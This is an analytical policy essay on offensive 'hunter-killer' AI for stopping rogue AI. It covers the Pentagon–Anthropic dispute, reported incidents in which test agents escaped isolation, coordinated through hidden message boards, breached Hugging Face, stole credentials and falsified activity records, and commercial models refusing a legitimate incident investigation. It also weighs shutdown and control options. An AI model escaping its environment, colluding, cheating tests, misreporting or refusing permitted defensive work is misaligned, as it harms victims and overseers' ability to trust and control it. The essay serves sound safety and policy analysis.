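A rogue AI could try to defeat a hunter AI by impersonating the hunter's operators. Digital signatures would help, since the hunter could ignore any stop order that wasn't signed with the operators' secret key. But a rogue that controls a machine can block genuine orders. The makers could program the hunter to stop whenever it had heard nothing for ten minutes, but the rogue could then disable it by cutting the connection. If the hunter instead keeps running without contact, its operators may be unable to stop it. Better training can't remove this tradeoff, because it results from the rogue's control of the network connection.

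Supporters can answer that building an offensive AI need not affect any other AI. Fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged, so a government could keep the offensive copy on an isolated network while everyone else used the original.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon already uses Claude Gov, a separate version of a commercial model. Anthropic supplies the model to the military or its contractors, who test each new version before using it. After that, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read what its users type. Claude Gov shows that a government can run its own version of a model without changing the public one, though it isn't built to hunt hostile AIs.

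Keeping an offensive AI separate from other models is a good answer to the fear that it would corrupt them, but it doesn't make the offensive AI itself safer. The separation also has to cover training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model could acquire another model's traits by training on data the other model had generated, even data that seemed unrelated to those traits, such as lists of numbers, if both had started from the same base model. A defensive AI trained on an offensive AI's records might therefore pick up some of its habits. Developers could reduce the risk by starting the defensive AI from a different base model, or by training it only on finished patches instead of the full records.

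A narrow attacking AI may be harder to build than a separate one. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI's hacking ability comes mainly from general reasoning and programming skill, not memorised attacks. If they are right, a narrow model would be weak at hunting a hostile AI. A government that wanted a strong one would probably start with a leading company's general model, and would want the company's restrictions removed.

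### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon fought Anthropic for most of 2026 over the company's restrictions on military use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and kills people without a human decision.

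In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had written existing surveillance law without anticipating what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

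The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. It also feared losing a tool during a war. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The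 formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that such grounds did not justify blacklisting Anthropic.

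*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what the company did. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson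 dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't ban it across the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (petition summarised in Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed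 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is good evidence that a government will press a developer hard to drop its limits. It is much weaker evidence that offensive cyber work causes this pressure, because Anthropic had already agreed to that work and its terms might well have allowed a hunter-killer AI.

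The appeals court's reasoning may matter more for safety work than the lost contract. If training a model to refuse a task can count as manipulating it, a developer that wants military business has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models. The Pentagon has a legitimate worry, because operators need to know in advance what a model will refuse. A hunter AI that stopped halfway through removing a rogue AI could leave a hospital's computers in a worse state than before. But the Pentagon could address this by testing the model and agreeing on its limits in the contract, without requiring a model that has no limits.

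One company's refusal also achieves little if a competitor will do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", but as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

### Secrecy and staff

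The evidence that military work drives away staff is weak. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Some AI workers clearly care about military limits, but neither case shows that a company lost enough safety researchers to weaken its work. A programme to stop a rogue AI might attract some safety researchers.

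Secrecy could do more harm, because researchers learn a lot from other people's failures. AISI published an account of how its own exercise led to attacks on the live internet. An agency with a classified hunter AI would have good reasons to keep a similar failure secret, such as the risk that the details might help a rogue AI.

Claude Gov already has a milder version of this problem. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If the model began to misbehave on a classified network, the people who trained it might never find out unless the military told them. This seems fairly easy to fix, since Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance and its cleared staff could receive reports. But researchers at other companies, who may be making the same mistake, still wouldn't hear about it.

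### The case for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues think that refusing to build offensive AI is the more dangerous choice. They begin with the cost of skilled labour, which has long protected unimportant targets. If an expert's time costs $2,000 per attempt and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an attack is profitable only if a success brings in more than $200,000. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $2, that threshold falls to $200, and small targets such as a dentist's surgery become worth attacking.

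They then argue that the usual safeguards won't stop such attackers. A model trained without hacking material can still reason about software. Further training can remove a model's refusals, and filters can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Restricting access fails once someone releases or steals a comparable model. Safeguards may delay attackers, but defenders must expect to face AI that has no safeguards.

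Under one proposal, defenders would build strong attacking agents first and use them to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. Developers would need tests that cover every stage of an attack. They would then train agents by reinforcement learning on cyber ranges, where it's easy to check whether an attack has worked.

The agents would never leave those ranges, which would have no route to the public internet and would log every action in a way that reveals tampering. Each version would take standard tests of its offensive skill, and the results would determine where it could operate. When an agent found a flaw, developers would turn its work into patches and into tests that check whether the flaw has come back. They would use these patches and tests to build defensive agents that detect and repair flaws, and would release only the defensive agents.

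Zhuo and colleagues argue that offensive AI is needed even if AI remains unreliable or stops improving, because criminals have profited from unreliable tools before and existing models already strain defences. Events have since supported both points. In February 2026, the best result they could list on CVE-Bench, a standard test of exploiting web flaws, was 12.5 per cent. By December, two models could reliably take over AISI's hardest cyber range.

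That progress also weakens part of their proposal. Defenders may not need to train a special model for attacking if they can get supervised access to a general-purpose model that already attacks well. They would still need the ranges, the records and a way to turn an attack into a repair.

Attack and defence are also harder to separate than the proposal suggests. An agent that finds a flaw and explains its cause has done much of an attacker's work, so criminals could misuse a "defensive" agent too. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping attacking skills in responsible hands will be hard and that a model's own training may not be enough, so they suggest controlling who can use the system. Isolating the system would need equal care, as AISI's live-internet incident showed.

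They have in mind a criminal who wants money, and their remedy is to patch software better. Their argument gives governments a strong reason to study AI attacks but no reason to send an AI onto other people's machines to hunt a hostile one, and they would forbid doing so.

### Letting defenders go first

A developer can also give defenders a strong model before attackers have one like it. Anthropic did this with Mythos under Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model. It then gave selected organisations access for defensive work, and later extended that access to government partners. Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

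Anthropic also said that more than 99 per cent of these flaws remained unpatched. The project had only just started, so it was too early to judge the results, but the figure shows that flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed, as Lohn feared.

The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly people make repairs. If organisations take *h* months to fix half of the known flaws, and the same time to fix half of the rest, the share still open after a head start of *L* months is:

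2^(−*L*/*h*)

If organisations take three months to repair half the flaws (*h*), a six-month head start leaves 25 per cent of them open when attackers catch up, and a one-month head start leaves 79 per cent. Halving the repair time would reduce these figures to about 6 and 63 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and attackers will concentrate on whatever remains open. Still, a short head start seems to help little unless organisations also repair flaws faster.

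Restricted release has other limits. The developer decides who gets access, and is less likely to choose a rural hospital than a large technology company. Each additional user also makes theft or misuse more likely. Releasing a model for defense doesn't ensure that every recipient will use it that way. Judge Lin's order cites reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos around April. The NSA had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years, and an agency that both attacks and defends could use the model to find flaws without disclosing them.

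Even so, Glasswing shows that a government can benefit from an AI capable of attacks without building one itself. Federal agencies were working with Anthropic on Mythos while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply chain risk, which was one reason Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage.

### Research, reserves and release

"Building offensive AI" can mean studying attacks on an isolated network, keeping a finished system for attacking hostile AI in reserve, or sending autonomous AI to attack other people's computers. These activities differ greatly in their risks to safety work and their benefit to defenders.

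| | Spoiled behaviour | Training to evade control | Secrecy and pressure on developers | Benefit to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on isolated networks | Possible, but contained | Avoidable in most studies | Low if researchers publish | High if owners get the fixes |
| Hunter in reserve | Possible, and hard to rule out | Hard to avoid | High | Low if its makers keep flaws secret |
| Attackers in the field | Possible, with real victims | Hard to avoid | High | Low |

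Researchers can study most attacks without rewarding an AI agent for escaping its own operators. A few experiments may require such rewards, for instance to test whether training an agent to fight a hostile AI also teaches it to ignore stop orders. That is a good reason to run those experiments on an isolated network, where researchers can learn from a bad result and it does little damage.

Even keeping a hunter AI in reserve would require a permanent programme. Computer owners would keep patching the flaws it relied on and replacing the systems it was trained to attack, so its makers would have to keep finding new flaws and retraining it. Each new version could behave differently from the last and would need testing again. The makers would also have to protect the hunter from theft for as long as it existed, even if no government ever used it.

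Research can turn into an offensive reserve without a formal decision to build one, because the same agent could serve both purposes. An outside inspector could look for this change by checking whether researchers still report the flaws they find, whether the agent can reach the internet, and whether its training rewards it for avoiding its operators. Flaw reporting is probably the easiest to check, and a laboratory that has stopped reporting flaws is probably saving them to exploit later.

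## Real incidents and crisis exercises

Outside the laboratory, companies have already had to stop AI agents that broke into other people's computers without orders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has recorded 44 cases in which AI companies' agents escaped from tests, misreported their results or did something else their users had not wanted. In the best-documented attack of this kind, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and nobody is known to have sent an AI to hunt the agents.

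### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

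*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 1,200 agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

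The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. They recognised that this was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the others. Later agents had also followed instructions left by an earlier one in AISI's live-internet test, but this time hundreds of agents were involved.

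Investigators disagree slightly about the motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's inference that the agents were trying to cheat by getting the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted clues about how OpenAI would mark the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the marking system would check how they had got them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing that the agents attacked a company because of a mistaken belief about how a test would be marked.

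### Missed warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Agents began leaving each other notes in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the same kind of hacking test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

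A week later the agents overloaded the software store and it stopped working. Staff then discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and were building a new message board.

OpenAI therefore had a warning, and the power to stop the agents, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' communication was. A hunter-killer AI would have made no difference at that stage, because nobody had yet decided that the agents were a threat.

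Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI later ran records of the attack through the system that reviews its customers' agents. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This was a company's early test of its own product, done in hindsight, but it suggests that the behaviour was fairly easy to recognise.

### How the attack ended

The agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. By Sunday they had administrator access to parts of its network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's own AI helped to detect the intrusion by picking out related warning signs from the ordinary noise.

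At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running all at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues list as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. This was lucky for Hugging Face, and it may make the rest of the response look more effective than it was.

On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. The agents had also been working through a computer that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company, so Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them removed from it. Some agents noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked. One took this for a temporary fault and decided to wait. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

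It did all this without knowing whose agents they were. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it said it didn't know which model was behind it and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still running similar tests. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.

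OpenAI made the connection the next day, after its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

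Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used that family of models, but they then found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July. The owner needed nine days even with full access to its own computers, and anyone hunting a hostile AI would have to search other people's computers for an AI that was hiding.

The account of OpenAI's response comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all their records date from 7 July or later, and the company's response was outside their remit. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. Their count of the agents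 is probably about right, but OpenAI's explanation of its own delays deserves more caution.

### The break-ins at Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

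The earliest of these tests had presumably finished long before the public heard of them, so there was no running attacker left to pursue. Anthropic responded by halting its external hacking evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But stopping a test doesn't delete a package from someone else's computer, so the 15 systems would still have needed cleaning.

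### Whether shutdown was enough

These incidents support the case against a hunter-killer AI. Hundreds of cooperating agents broke into a technology company at machine speed, and people stopped them by changing credentials, rebuilding servers, contacting another company and ending the tests. The worst delays occurred because people failed to notice the agents or understand what they were doing, and more offensive power would not have shortened those delays.

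Hugging Face did need AI for its own defence, and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. The incident is a good argument for giving defenders a capable model with fewer restrictions, but the model only had to read records that Hugging Face already held, not break into anything.

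Supporters of a hunter can answer that shutdown worked only because the operator was easy to identify in the end and willing to act. OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on. As far as is known, none of the agents copied its model's weights elsewhere, and the programs they left on Hugging Face's servers relied on outside instructions, which stopped when the tests did. A rogue AI running on stolen hardware would have no operator who could shut it down this way, and no one could count on an operator who denied everything to shut its agents down. A legal power to order a shutdown might work on a reluctant company, but not on a hostile government.

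Both arguments are sound, but they concern different emergencies. The incidents are good evidence that shutdown works while an AI still depends on its developer's machines. They provide almost no evidence about an AI that has left those machines, and Palisade's experiments suggest that AIs are becoming able to leave, at least through badly defended servers. So far, though, the emergencies have been ones a developer can end.

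A hunter would also have had trouble finding the right target. On 13 July the visible trail led to a computer that a Modal customer had rented and to an account at another company whose password the agents had found online. Both belonged to bystanders. A hunter that wiped the first machine it reached would have harmed someone the agents had already hacked, and the agents would have kept running at OpenAI. A message to Modal worked without causing that harm.

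### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a much worse emergency. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and reported on it that October. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

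In the first half, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computers. The agents had begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and didn't communicate.

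Before the players knew the source of the attack, their advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

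The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps are all defensive, and a government could take them on the first day. But the players didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the many companies that owned them.

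Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but didn't know how. They asked for a means of counterattack and discussed options ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This is the exercise's strongest support for a hunter, because experienced officials facing the emergency it is meant for wished they had something like it.

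But wanting a weapon in a crisis isn't evidence that it would work, and the exercise ended before the players could find out what a counterattack would have done. The main priorities that Smith and colleagues drew from the discussions were the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. They didn't include a weapon. Players also asked for a private channel to China, communications that a rogue AI couldn't compromise, and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

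Some of their requests look more justified after the Hugging Face attack. They wanted to know quickly whose agents were attacking and whether the attack was an accident, and OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to establish both. They also wanted to understand a rogue AI's motives. Wijk and colleagues had access to the attackers' private reasoning, but still reached a different conclusion about the motive than the victim did.

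The designers of RAND's exercise deliberately focused on loss of control and assumed an AI that had already spread around the world, so it's not surprising that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Vermeer, who wrote the paper on hunter-killer AI, also helped write the exercise report, so the paper and the report aren't independent support for the idea.

### Mistaking a state for a rogue AI

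In the second half of the exercise, the players were told the right answer. A real government would have to act on a guess, which could be wrong in either direction.

| | A state launched the attack | A rogue AI launched the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Government blames a state** | It can threaten or retaliate against the right opponent | It threatens an innocent country and may lose that country's help |
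| **Government blames a rogue AI** | It may share its plans with the attacker, who can replace any agents it removes | It can seek help abroad, and a hunter has the right target |

Suppose China had launched the attack and the United States mistook it for a rogue AI. A hunter might delete thousands of agents, but their operators could watch how it worked and launch new ones that it couldn't recognise. If the hunter followed the agents into Chinese networks, China would see an American cyberattack. The United States might believe it was helping with a shared emergency while China believed a war had begun.

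The opposite mistake, blaming a state for a rogue AI's attack, could be worse. A hunter is no use against a rogue AI on Chinese servers if the government blames the Chinese state and is preparing to retaliate. The two countries would stop sharing information just when each needed the other to shut down machines on the other's territory. The rogue AI would keep spreading, and it could encourage the mistake by attacking through Chinese computers.

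A simple threshold shows how sure a government would need to be before sending a hunter into another country's networks. Count the benefit of stopping a rogue AI as 1 and the harm of wrongly attacking a state as *c*. If *p* is the chance that the attacker really is a rogue AI, and *w* is the chance that the hunter works, sending it does more good than harm only if

*p* > *c* / (*w* + *c*)

If the harm is four times the benefit and the hunter always works, the government must be more than 80 per cent sure. If the hunter works half the time, the government must be about 89 per cent sure. When the other country has nuclear weapons, the harm could be far more than four times the benefit.

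Gathering evidence takes time, though. OpenAI's agents began taking data from Hugging Face on 11 July, and the companies identified the source on 20 July. In nine days, a rogue AI that doubled its copies every two days would grow to about 23 times as many copies. Sending a hunter early may mean hitting the wrong target, while waiting makes its task much bigger. Investing in faster attribution would reduce both risks and be useful even if nobody built a hunter.

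Attribution may also be harder against an adversary that tries to prevent it. The name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's records was a good clue, but it showed only that the attack had passed through that server. A state could route an attack through an AI company to make it look like an accident. Evidence from the agents may also be unreliable, since Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their activity records. Those were small experiments meant to fool an automated marker, and the investigators spotted them, but a more capable AI might falsify its records more convincingly.

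In a case between these two, a state's own AI might escape its control, and the state might deny it out of embarrassment or fear. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he could say so because OpenAI had explained what happened. Rival governments would find it much harder to believe each other. RAND's players wanted a channel to China, and this distrust is a good reason to set one up before anyone needs it.

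### Language models in nuclear crises

A government short of time might be tempted to let an AI decide when to attack. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, provided some evidence of how AI might make such decisions in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

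In about 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or met its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down.

GPT-5.2's behaviour is the most relevant to a hunter. It was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A hunter would nearly always face a deadline, because the rogue AI would be spreading. If testers gave a hunter plenty of time, it might behave more cautiously than it would in an emergency.

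There are good reasons not to read too much into the 95 per cent figure. Critics object that the game's rules encourage escalation, and a model that detects it is in a game has no real consequences to take into account. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample. No humans played under the same rules, so the result doesn't show that people would have been more careful. RAND's human players also leaned towards more aggressive responses when they feared further attacks. Better models were available by the end of 2026.

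The games also tested a different decision from most of those a hunter would make. Choosing whether to use a nuclear weapon is more like deciding whether to launch a hunter, or whether to let it follow a rogue AI into a foreign military network, than like choosing which file to delete. Payne's results are a reason to keep those two decisions with people. This needn't take much time if governments have prepared, since an official can decide on a launch far more quickly than investigators can work out who is attacking.

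Exercises like Payne's and RAND's can show what players do with the options and information they are given, and which plans nobody has made. They can't show how likely a crisis is or whether a weapon would work, because the designers decide both. RAND plans further runs with better-developed options, including some in which players can attribute the attack quickly. It could also give some groups a hunter and a confident but wrong report about who was attacking. If most of those groups launched the hunter, that would be a serious warning about the risk of keeping one ready.

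## Plans that rely on shutdown, isolation and hardening

A government that decides against a hunter-killer AI still needs a plan for stopping a hostile AI. The alternatives range from nuclear explosions in space to a treaty that halts AI development, and some look worse than a hunter-killer AI. How well each would work depends mostly on where the hostile AI is running, which might be a data centre whose owner the authorities know, thousands of other people's machines, or computers that an enemy state protects.

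### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considered using such pulses to destroy the computers a rogue AI runs on. The pulse begins with a very short burst that creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At the usual benchmark for peak strength, 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy a small device connected to it.

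The pulse is close to that strength only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one detonation below 100 kilometres could affect more than a million square kilometres, but would exceed three-quarters of peak strength over only about 100,000. A higher explosion would spread the pulse more widely but weaken it, and beyond a certain size a bigger warhead adds little. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would therefore take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and the length of the gaps needed is unknown.

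The AI might survive the attack. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are particularly well shielded. The long lines of the power grid would probably suffer more damage, so people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight what was left of the AI. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

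It's hard to think of a case in which bombardment would be the best choice. If the authorities know which data centres the AI occupies, they can cut the power to them, as Vermeer points out. Otherwise, they would have to bombard much of the inhabited world.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examined three ways to do it.

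One plan uses the border gateway protocol, the system by which networks announce the addresses they can reach. If all the largest providers withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these providers, and most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also reverse the withdrawals automatically.

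Another plan would shut down the domain name system, which translates names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have far fewer people to persuade. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A rogue AI could also save the numbers and carry on. People rely on names much more than software does, so the shutdown might hamper the responders more than the AI.

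The last way is to disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would keep working.

Gruetzemacher notes that even a partial shutdown would disrupt a rogue AI. If the shutdown slowed connections from one gigabit a second to one megabit a second, copying a model with 100 gigabytes of weights would take more than nine days instead of about 13 minutes. An AI that had been doubling its number of copies every two days would then spread much more slowly, although its existing copies could still exchange short messages.

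None of these methods removes the AI. People would still have to do that, and they would have to coordinate without the internet while hospitals, banks and water companies also tried to work without it. Governments already cut off internet access to suppress protests, so a switch that could disconnect a whole country would be open to abuse.

### A lawful emergency brake

*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), published in The Hill, proposes a narrower plan: an early-warning system, a legal power to shut down dangerous computing in the United States, and a way to isolate dangerous AI operating abroad. Rob Wasinger worked on Trump's 2016 transition team, and Jianli Yang, a former Tiananmen student leader, is a fellow at the Center for the National Interest.

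The early warnings would come from mandatory incident reports, independent monitoring and intelligence from companies that run infrastructure. The government would need its own experts so that it needn't rely on developers' assurances. Wasinger and Yang also want to protect and reward whistleblowers, since engineers often notice dangers before regulators do. These measures address a real weakness, as OpenAI's staff saw alarms two weeks before the company's agents reached Hugging Face but didn't understand how serious they were. An outside expert might have understood, but only if somebody had thought the alarms worth reporting.

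Data centres have backup generators, so cutting the grid supply isn't enough to shut one down. Operators would therefore need to be able to switch off their own systems when lawfully ordered to. Wasinger and Yang also want chips that can verify their location and that the authorities can disable when the law requires it.

This would work best soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has become independent but still relies on computers that people can identify. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, so the authorities may have to act at several sites at once.

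Wasinger and Yang want extraordinary evidence before any shutdown, but they also say a threat may develop within hours. One standard of proof is unlikely to suit every case. Suppose a rogue AI's escape would cost $2 billion. Closing one data centre for a day at a cost of $20 million is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency exceeds 1 per cent. For a national shutdown costing $1 billion, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. The government should therefore require little proof for a brief, local shutdown and a great deal for a national one.

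Gruetzemacher divides responses into three classes by scale. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures are wider, such as closing cloud regions or dividing up networks, and Class 2 means widespread shutdowns of power and industry. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. For an AI that resists, he wants officials to escalate deliberately, with more senior approval at each step, and to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

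An automatic breaker might have helped OpenAI on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours after an alarm to begin stopping the tests. But false alarms would also trip it, and an attacker could trip it on purpose to shut a company down. Gruetzemacher wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the system by default, which is safer against a rogue AI but makes sabotage easier.

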